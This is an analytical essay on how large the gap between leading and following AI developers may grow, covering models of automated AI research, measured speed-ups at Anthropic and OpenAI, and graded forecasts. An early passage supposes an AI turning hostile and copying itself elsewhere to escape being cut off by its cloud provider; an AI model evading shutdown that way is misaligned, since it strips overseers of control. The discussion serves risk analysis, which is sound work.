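Defenders are at a disadvantage when their computing power is scattered. Suppose an attacker has a million agents and 1,000 companies have 1,000 agents each, all running the same model. The two sides are equal in total, but the attacker can send all its agents against one company and outnumber that company's agents 1,000 to one. The companies can make up some of the difference by sharing what they learn, because once one of them finds a flaw, all of them can fix it.

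Stopping an AI at its source requires control over the machines it runs on, but not a good model. If an AI at OpenAI or Anthropic turned hostile, the cloud providers that rent them their chips could cut off its power, provided they noticed in time and it had not copied itself elsewhere. Amazon might therefore be a better check on Anthropic's AI than a rival developer with an equal model in another country. Google DeepMind has no comparable outside provider, since it runs mostly on its parent company's chips.

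A contest that lasts for months, such as a race to build drones or factories, would require the most computing power. A follower with the leader's benchmark score but a tenth of its computing power would need some other advantage, perhaps in manufacturing, where China is strong.

### Measuring power directly

An evaluator could measure how much an advantage in computing power helps an attacker by adding defenders to a simulated network like AISI's, which currently has none. The same model would attack and defend. The evaluator would first give both sides equal computing power, then give the attacker three, ten and 100 times as much as the defender, and record the ratio at which the defender starts to lose half the time. Repeating the test with a defending model six months older would show how much extra computing power it takes to make up for that lag.

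The evaluator would then compare these ratios with real ones. That requires estimating how many agents each developer, including the Chinese ones, could run, and how fast, on the chips it could devote to them within a few days. If the older model held out against an attacker with ten times its budget, a follower could be short of chips and several months behind and still protect itself. If a defender using the same model as the attacker lost when the attacker had three times its budget, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be too weak to protect itself, even if it matched the leader's score on every index.

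## How automated research could change the size of a lead

If AI speeds up AI research, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while falling further behind in capability. Simple algebra shows how far behind it would fall and which facts matter most.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

Let x be a developer's capability in points, and let f(x) be the number of points a month it gains once it has reached level x. Its progress then follows

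x′ = f(x),

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. If better AI makes research faster, f(x) rises as x rises.

Suppose the leader and the follower both obey this law, and the follower is T months behind. The time needed to get from one level to another depends only on f, so it is the same for both. The follower therefore reaches every level T months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. The gap in level equals the leader's gain over the past T months, so it grows whenever the leader speeds up.

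In a hypothetical example, the leader is four months ahead and both developers gain 1 point a month, so the gap is 4 points. At some threshold, perhaps when AI can run most experiments unaided, a developer's pace jumps to 5 points a month. The follower reaches the threshold four months after the leader, and by then the gap is 20 points. That is 20 months of progress at the old pace, and the gap keeps growing if the pace keeps rising.

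Real developers don't follow exactly the same law. A follower with fewer chips might move at half the leader's pace at every level. If the leader covers a stretch of progress in six months, this follower needs 12, so a four-month lag would grow to ten. Cheaper chips and published methods shorten the lag because they speed up both developers at once, like the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars.

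### Whether copying speeds up too

The follower can also copy. Let G be the level gap, v_L the leader's pace, v_F the pace the follower could manage from its own discoveries, and s the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Then

G′ = v_L − v_F − sG.

The gap stops changing when copying offsets the leader's advantage in discovery, which happens at G = (v_L − v_F)/s. The lag is this settled gap divided by the leader's pace. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

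| | v_L | v_F | s per month | Settled gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any speed-up | 1 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 4 points | 4 months |
| Both discover five times as fast | 5 | 2.5 | 1/8 | 20 points | 4 months |
| Only the leader does | 5 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 36 points | 7.2 months |
| Both discover and copy five times as fast | 5 | 2.5 | 5/8 | 4 points | 0.8 months |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap is about 14 points after three months and 21 after six, and it eventually settles at 36.

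When both developers make discoveries five times as fast, the gap ends up at 4 points if copying speeds up too, and at 20 if it doesn't.

AI would probably speed up part of the copying. AI agents could work out a rival's methods faster than people can, but they couldn't make the rival release its model any sooner. Suppose copying takes eight months, with two spent waiting for a release and six spent on work that AI makes five times faster. Copying would then take 3.2 months, and the gap would settle at 8 points. If the leader instead became more secretive and copying took 16 months, the gap would settle at 40 points.

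### How strongly AI research feeds itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines how much progress could speed up if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson estimate that better software has been doubling what the same chips can do about every six months. They guess that a developer with millions of automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. Progress could then accelerate further or slow down, because each improvement adds research capacity but also makes the next improvement harder to find.

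They explain the two outcomes with a toy model in which each AI writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI needs two months, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in six weeks, and each later doubling is quicker than the last. The model then reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

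Forethought sums up the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates, and when r is below 1 they get longer.

The best-supported estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, from Epoch AI's work on computer vision. The next table applies that range to a leader that automates its research four months before the follower, assuming the leader's first doubling takes one month.

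| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Leader's doublings in four months | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 3.3 | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 4 | 24 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 6.4 | 38 months |
| 2.4 | 33% shorter | No limit in the model after three months | – |

Even if r is 0.8 and progress is already slowing, a four-month lead grows to the equivalent of 20 months of ordinary progress. For a lead this short, the sudden speedup when AI takes over the research matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. But if r were as high as 2.4, the leader would reach the limits of software before the follower had automated anything.

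The evidence on r is thin. Epoch AI's central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. For language models, Forethought could cite only a preliminary internal analysis suggesting that r was at least as high as in computer vision. The estimates also measure research effort by the number of researchers. The computer vision estimate is based on the compute needed to train an AI system, whereas the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one.

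Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated these ideas in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that full automation would at first multiply the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, and that r lay between 0.4 and 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If progress were steady during that year, a four-month lead would equal a year of ordinary progress in the three-year case and 40 months in the ten-year case.

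The simulation also requires an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In a LessWrong discussion, one of the two said they had interviewed people about possible gains and asked others to review the results. He called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the range should be much wider, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range should also put more weight on progress stopping early, so the 60% and 20% are best read as rough judgements.

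A newer model suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human staff or training compute. They model the two ways that better algorithms affect the discovery of new ones. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then does research.

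The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum of all the routes. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is above 1. Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. Suppose it also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 1%. The second route then adds 0.5, for a total of 0.9, so progress would fade without more people or chips.

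Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think this figure is rising. The estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may not apply to the rest of research.

A leader can gain from its AI well before that threshold. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lag is about 4.7 points. If each point adds 9% to research productivity, the leader's AI makes its research about 50% more productive than the follower's, given the same staff and chips. At 15% a point, it would be about 92% more productive. Both advantages are far smaller than in the case where the leader speeds up fivefold and the follower not at all, because a follower with a slightly older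 model would already be getting much of the benefit.

### What published models imply for the follower

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat AI research as a single project, with no follower. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, at least compares how different kinds of explosion would distribute power. They expect an explosion based on software alone to concentrate power in one country or company by default, because it needs nothing from anyone else. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also improves chips and builds the factories that make them, to spread power across many countries and industries.

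*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers together. Its central quantity compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. It works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away.

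Improvements can also spread between developers, so each improvement may lead to more than one equal improvement across a group even when no member would reach that rate alone. Suppose there are two developers, and an improvement at either one leads in the next cycle to another 0.7 times as large at the same developer and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Each developer's progress would die away if it worked alone, but with the spread between them, their combined improvement grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle.

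Burtsev compares three imaginary research environments. AGI here means AI that is broadly competent across a chosen set of tasks, and the years run from 2026 until the first developer reaches AGI.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between developers | Weak | Strong | Uneven |
| Research effort | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Months for an improvement to feed back | 3.6 | 6 | 12 |
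| Years to AGI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Years from AGI to superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The gap between the closed laboratories widens because the one with the strongest internal feedback gains a little more in each cycle. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed laboratories take, and with less effort. Sharing therefore involves a tradeoff for anyone who wants powerful AIs to check one another. It keeps the followers closer to the leader, but it can also speed up the whole field and leave everyone less time to prepare defences.

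The specific years mean little, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the amount of sharing to illustrate the mechanisms, and set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with expert surveys. But one of the single-developer scenarios shows that being only a short way behind might not help a follower much. With the strongest feedback, the leader goes from AGI to superintelligence in 5.4 months. A follower four months behind on the same path would reach AGI only about six weeks before the leader had superintelligence.

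*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for RAND, is the most direct study of a follower that falls behind. It models two competing economies, one of which starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. Each year the technology gap changes by a fixed proportion, λ. The leader's use of AI also widens the gap by generating experience that improves the technology. A negative λ has the same effect as copying in the equation for G, while a positive λ means that a larger gap widens faster, because the leader uses better AI to build better AI.

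Sytsma doesn't know the value of λ, so he simulates many values between −0.30 and +0.50 a year. If nothing else affected it, the gap would halve in 2.3 years at −0.30 and double in 1.4 years at +0.50. The follower converges on the leader in about a fifth of the simulated races. In many others, the leader's income grows to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and λ is positive in 96% of those cases.

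These proportions reflect the chosen range more than real conditions. Five-eighths of the range lies above zero, so the gap was bound to reinforce itself in most runs. The lower limit comes from studies of how quickly research and development loses its value in ordinary industries, and AI developers may well copy one another faster than that.

The upper limit, about 0.5, has a different problem. Sytsma supposes that only the leader automates its research and that this quadruples its software progress. He then assumes that half of software progress counts toward the quality of its technology and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. But this calculation seems to produce a fixed amount that the leader adds to the gap each year, whereas the model multiplies the existing gap by it. The model therefore makes the gap grow exponentially on his logarithmic scale, when a fixed amount would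 make it grow in a straight line.

Sytsma's results on timing are more useful. Extending the leader's initial advantage from three months to two years hardly changes how many followers converge, because in this kind of model the head start affects only the size of the gap, while feedback determines whether it grows or shrinks. With fast investment, the longer head start raises the share of races that end in a 100-fold income gap from 46% to 62%. Sytsma also tests a strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when the leader's income is five times the follower's. The package prevents a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases with a negative λ but in only 12% of those with a positive one. A follower facing a self-reinforcing gap will therefore probably act too late if it waits until the gap is obvious.

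Sytsma notes that if catching up became proportionally faster as the gap widened, the gap in some of the runaway cases would level off, though at a very large size. Catching up might speed up in this way if the follower had more to copy, or if its government became alarmed and paid for a crash programme.

### Experiments, training time and diminishing returns

The usual objection to all these models is that AI research needs more than researchers. Thousands of AI agents could propose experiments, but a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of them. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among several inputs that could hold back progress, along with human judgement, data, and the compute needed to train models and run research agents. They also note that past progress in algorithms depended on continued growth in compute. If that growth drove much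 of the progress, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument works for ideas that researchers can test on small models. It is weaker for ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with model size, because a small test may not reveal how good they are.

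A bottleneck would reduce the leader's speed-up without eliminating it. Suppose 30% of research time goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. Research as a whole would then go 2.7 times as fast, and a four-month lead would equal about 11 months of progress at the old pace. Even if AI did its share instantly, the lead would equal only about 13 months. Without the bottleneck, the tenfold speed-up would make it 40 months.

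But scarce compute would hold back some developers more than others. The leading American developers have far more chips than their Chinese rivals, so they could run more experiments with the same AI. If experiments are the main constraint, everyone progresses more slowly, but the follower stays slower than the leader and falls further behind in time. People who cite this bottleneck as a reason not to fear a runaway leader are right that it would slow progress, but they may be wrong that it would keep the lead from growing.

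Training time is another limit, because a new model takes months to train and its makers can't use it for research until then. In Burtsev's model, adding researchers or chips doesn't remove this limit. If the reproduction number is 2 and the full cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months. Forethought expects developers to shorten their training runs as algorithms get more efficient. They could, though today they tend to use such savings to train larger models. A developer that can accept somewhat lower quality in exchange for a shorter cycle would gain an advantage that test scores don't show.

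Diminishing returns would eventually help the follower. The leader in the earlier example, which is four months ahead and speeds up fivefold, might run out of easy discoveries after gaining 30 points and fall back to its old pace.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 points |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 points |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 20 points |
| 10 | 34 | 30 | 4 points |

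After ten months the gap is back where it started. Burtsev similarly concludes that within a single line of research, progress gets harder near some limit and the feedback fades until a new idea moves the limit. So an explosion that burns out need not give the leader a lasting lead in AI, but it does give the leader several months with far better AI than anyone else. That might be long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or it might be too short to build anything.

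### Using the leader's AI to catch up

A follower might not need to build an automated researcher, because it could rent one. Parker Whitfill, a METR researcher and one of Cunningham's co-authors, imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. Whitfill therefore doubts Amodei's argument that self-improving AI would secure America's lead over China.

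This goes further than distillation because the follower uses the leader's model to do new research, rather than just imitating its answers. It also breaks the assumption that each developer's pace depends only on its own AI. In the earlier example, the follower sped up after four months and the gap settled at 20 points. If the leader releases its research model after two months and the follower can use it fully, the follower speeds up then, when the leader is 10 points past the threshold and the follower is 2 points short of it. The gap then settles at 12 points.

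To take the lead, the follower would need to use GPT-8 better than OpenAI does. OpenAI has had the model for longer and can start on GPT-9 before releasing GPT-8. It also knows how it trained GPT-8, which its customers don't. Whitfill's shortcut mainly saves a follower money and time. It would put the follower ahead only if the leader paused or made a mistake, or if the follower had a good idea of its own.

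The leader could also try to stop competitors from using its model, though Whitfill asks how it could do so, legally or technically. Contracts have done little to stop distillation. Patel suggests that the company could block its public model from doing advanced AI research, but much of that research looks like ordinary programming, and a filter strict enough to stop it would annoy paying customers.

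Keeping the best model inside the company is a more reliable defence, as Whitfill recognises. In the example, if the leader keeps the research model to itself for four months or more, the follower gains nothing from the eventual release and the gap returns to 20 points.

Even if the leader released its model quickly, some followers would benefit much more than others. An American rival with a million chips of its own could rent the leader's agents and run the experiments they propose. A Chinese developer might have to buy access through resellers, risk losing it halfway through a project, and run the experiments on far fewer chips.

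## What has been measured of research speed-ups and their spread

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. METR interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

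The best outside estimate for any developer relies mainly on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

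The Indian Express reports that METR is confident Anthropic did not get this result by increasing its training compute faster than before. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. In April, Anthropic had credited a similar upward bend in its scores to human research, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

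A *research speed-up* is a developer's pace with AI assistance divided by what its pace would be without it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the company would otherwise be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. The speed-up is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the pace rose 1.3-fold and about 2.1 if it tripled. These figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. They are all well below the hypothetical fivefold jump that turned a four-month lead into 20 months of ordinary progress.

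The estimates rose during 2026. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be starting to accelerate but that it was too early to tell. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the pace was at least 1.5 times what it had been, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is its most worrying finding and also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

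Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain itself. METR's estimate is compatible with this, because AI can make research 1.7 times as fast without each improvement leading to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow ability at AI research benchmarks from broad ability at economically valuable work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer tasks may not have doubled.

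### What the laboratories report about their own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

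Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. A company that has already tuned its training code can't expect to make it 52 times as fast.

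Claude does well when a task has a clear score. In one experiment, Anthropic's agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic measured how far they closed the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

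Judging what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5's. At 127 other points where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often correct a researcher's mistake, but it would make research worse if it made every decision.

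In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic applied the scale to Slack messages and other work records. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. This level, AL4, means that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously.

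The index isn't based on a standard method, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% share is also a poor measure of speed. Suppose the work Claude leads would have taken 26% of researchers' time without AI. If Claude finished all of it instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

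OpenAI has published measurements of a similar kind. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Until June, the agents had worked less than the staff.

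An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the result was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs help with half a day's work is still useful, as an intern is, but it isn't much like a researcher who can work alone. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

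### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Writing code is one part of research. If it takes a quarter of a researcher's time, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole job go only 1.28 times as fast.

In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which writes many versions of a program and keeps improving the best, made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, a much smaller gain but still a valuable one because training is so expensive.

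The extra code may also be less valuable than the code engineers wrote before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable without saving four years of research. People also have to check what the agents write, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

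More experiments need not mean faster progress either. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that it also had much more computing power, so the agents may account for little of the increase.

Employees' estimates of their productivity gains are much higher than the measured change in pace. In a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55, meaning that AI helped about as much as if everyone worked 1.55 times as fast. By the autumn, the average estimate in informal polls of staff who used Anthropic's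 best internal model was about 12 times.

There is good reason to prefer a lower figure. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, though people may still be poor judges of how much they help. In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it, so the survey's weaknesses don't show that the risk is small.

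Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' output would not make progress four times as fast, because they would have to test their ideas on the same limited supply of chips. If, for illustration, a 1% rise in researchers' output raised the pace of progress by 0.5%, fourfold output would double the pace, and Redwood's figure of 1.55 times would raise it by about 25%. Staff could therefore feel many times more productive while their company's models improved about twice as fast.

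*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the best outside test of whether agents can do research that has no fixed score. Its researchers gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

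Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. But the result fits well with Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors. Those agents had a score to improve, while the agents working on the NeurIPS questions had to decide what would count as an answer. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, with few moments of inspiration. Hanson said much the same about innovation in general. If they are right, agents that lack good judgement can still speed up most of the work while a few people direct it.

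### Whether followers get the same speed-up

Google probably gets some of the same benefit. AlphaEvolve was improving Google's training code in 2025, and Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. That is less than Anthropic's 80%, but the figures are hard to compare because Google's engineers also maintain search, maps and many other products.

Chinese developers use their own models in research too. MiniMax claimed in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30–50% of the workflow of its reinforcement-learning team. It also said that an early version had revised the software through which it writes code over more than 100 rounds, and had improved its results on internal tests by 30%. DeepSeek wrote in its V4 technical report that it had surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used the model for coding, and that slightly more than half said it was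 ready to be their main coding model.

MiniMax's 30–50% and Anthropic's 26% for August are not directly comparable, so the higher figure doesn't show that MiniMax was ahead. MiniMax described one team's routine, while Anthropic tried to count all its research and used a stricter definition. These reports show that followers have started automating research, but not how much faster it makes them.

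Anthropic's own history gives a rough idea of how much a follower loses by using an older model. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic staff gave it, up from about 26% in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. On SemiAnalysis' tests, Moonshot matched Opus 4.5 only in the spring of 2026. If Moonshot's staff had similar tasks and tools, their model would have succeeded at about a quarter of their most open-ended tasks that spring, compared with about three quarters for Claude at Anthropic.

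The comparison is crude, because Anthropic's staff may have changed what they asked for and Claude judged the results. But it suggests that a lag of five or six months can mean a large difference in how much work a developer can delegate. A follower could avoid some of that disadvantage by renting a better model, as Whitfill suggests, but it can't rent the internal models that Anthropic's staff use.

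The number of agents matters as well. Anthropic had about 30,000 running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, the median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth consumed more than $7,000 a day. Followers can use cheaper models, though one that needs more correction saves less of a researcher's time.

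Most likely, the leading American companies all have a noticeable speed-up and Chinese developers have a smaller one. The estimate for the smaller developers is mostly an inference from their older models and scarcer chips.

### Using the gap as a test

If AI were speeding up one leader much more than its rivals, that leader's models should pull ahead. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. The old pace was about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so if only one developer doubled its pace, it would gain about 14 points on the others in a year.

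The first row below uses scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the others use later editions of the same index. Because Epoch AI keeps revising its scores, the gap within each row is more reliable than the rise from one row to the next.

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Anthropic's best model | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 150.3 | 149.9 | 0.4 |
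| Late May 2026 | 159.4 | 156.2 | 3.2 |
| End of June 2026 | 161.3 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Early September 2026 | 167 | 165 | 2 |
| Late November 2026 | About 174 | About 174 | About 0 |

If Anthropic had doubled its pace in November 2025 while OpenAI kept to the old pace, Anthropic would have been about 10 points ahead by early September 2026, but it was 2 points behind. By late November 2026 it would have been 14 points ahead, but the two were level. So it is very unlikely that Anthropic alone doubled its pace for the whole year, at least in the models the companies released.

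A smaller advantage could easily have escaped notice. If Anthropic alone had moved 1.3 times as fast, it would have gained only about 4 points in a year, and Epoch AI's revisions alone can change a gap by 2 or 3 points. OpenAI might also have had less help from AI and made up for it with more chips.

The test can't detect a speed-up that both companies share. Each gained about 24 points in the 12 months to late November, about 1.7 times the average pace since September 2024. Revisions to the scale may explain part of the rise, but it is also what we would expect if AI were speeding up research at both companies. The two could then stay level with each other while pulling further ahead of everyone else. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index did double between June and November, though a change in the index's method caused some of the increase.

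Scores also show the effects of research only after a delay. According to the Mythos Preview digest in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the slope of the index reflects the work that went into building a model, not what that model will contribute to the next one. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research in August, but some of that work will show up only in models trained later. Unreleased models add to the delay. The best models' scores are also less certain than those of older models, because few tests are hard enough for them.

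The larger the speed-up, the sooner a breakaway would show in the gap. In Epoch AI's record, no developer has taken the lead from more than about 6.5 points behind, so a larger gap would be a reasonable warning sign. The next table shows how long the gap would take to pass 6.5 points if two developers started level, one sped up, and the other continued at 14 points a year.

| Leader's pace compared with its rival's | Points gained on the rival each month | Months until the gap reaches 6.5 points |
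|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 11 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 3 times | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 times | 4.7 | 1.4 |

One large gap wouldn't be enough evidence, because a rival may be about to release a better model. It would be more convincing if the leader were still more than 6.5 points ahead after each of its nearest rivals had released a new flagship, and if the gap were larger than it was a few months earlier in the same edition of the index. Waiting for those releases makes false alarms less likely, but it also delays the warning. If rivals take two months to release their next models, a leader moving five times as fast would be about 9 points ahead by then. If the leader kept its best models for its own researchers, its public scores might show no gap at all.

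## Forecasts of the gap and how they turned out

Much of what people say about the future of the gap is too vague to grade. Some claims give no date or measure, and many only estimate how large the gap is now. In the forecasts and estimates specific enough to check, people looking a year or more ahead tended to overestimate how far behind followers would be, while people reacting to a new Chinese model tended to underestimate the gap, judging by later tests.

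### Forecasts with a date

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME reported the estimate and suggested that the gap could shrink if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but Llama 4 was weak, and Chinese developers narrowed the gap instead. yaroslavvb found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in the spring of 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap on private tests was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

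Epoch AI's later figures make the fall look larger than it was. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of about three months, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the lag at four months in early 2026. But the October average goes back to January 2023, so it includes a period for which Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of a year. Much of the drop from 12 months to three must come from the change of method.

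In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that it would become much harder for open models to compete once leading developers stopped sharing their methods. DeepSeek released R1 seven months later, and open models have stayed within months of the frontier since. His larger claim, that America could keep a healthy lead if its developers protected their secrets, can't be judged yet because it depended on much stricter security than they adopted.

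*AI 2027* predicted that the other American developers would be three to nine months behind the leader in late 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put the actual gap at zero to two months. A reader complained that it didn't name the leading company, which does make the new figure hard to check, but *AI 2027* clearly overestimated the lead.

The scenario also puts China three to six months behind through 2028. Most estimates for 2026 have been between four and eight months, so the forecast gap has been slightly too small so far. The AI Futures Project made this forecast assuming that China would start pooling its chips in one national project in 2026. Chinese developers have stayed nearly that close as separate companies, which suggests the group underestimated how much they could do without pooling their chips.

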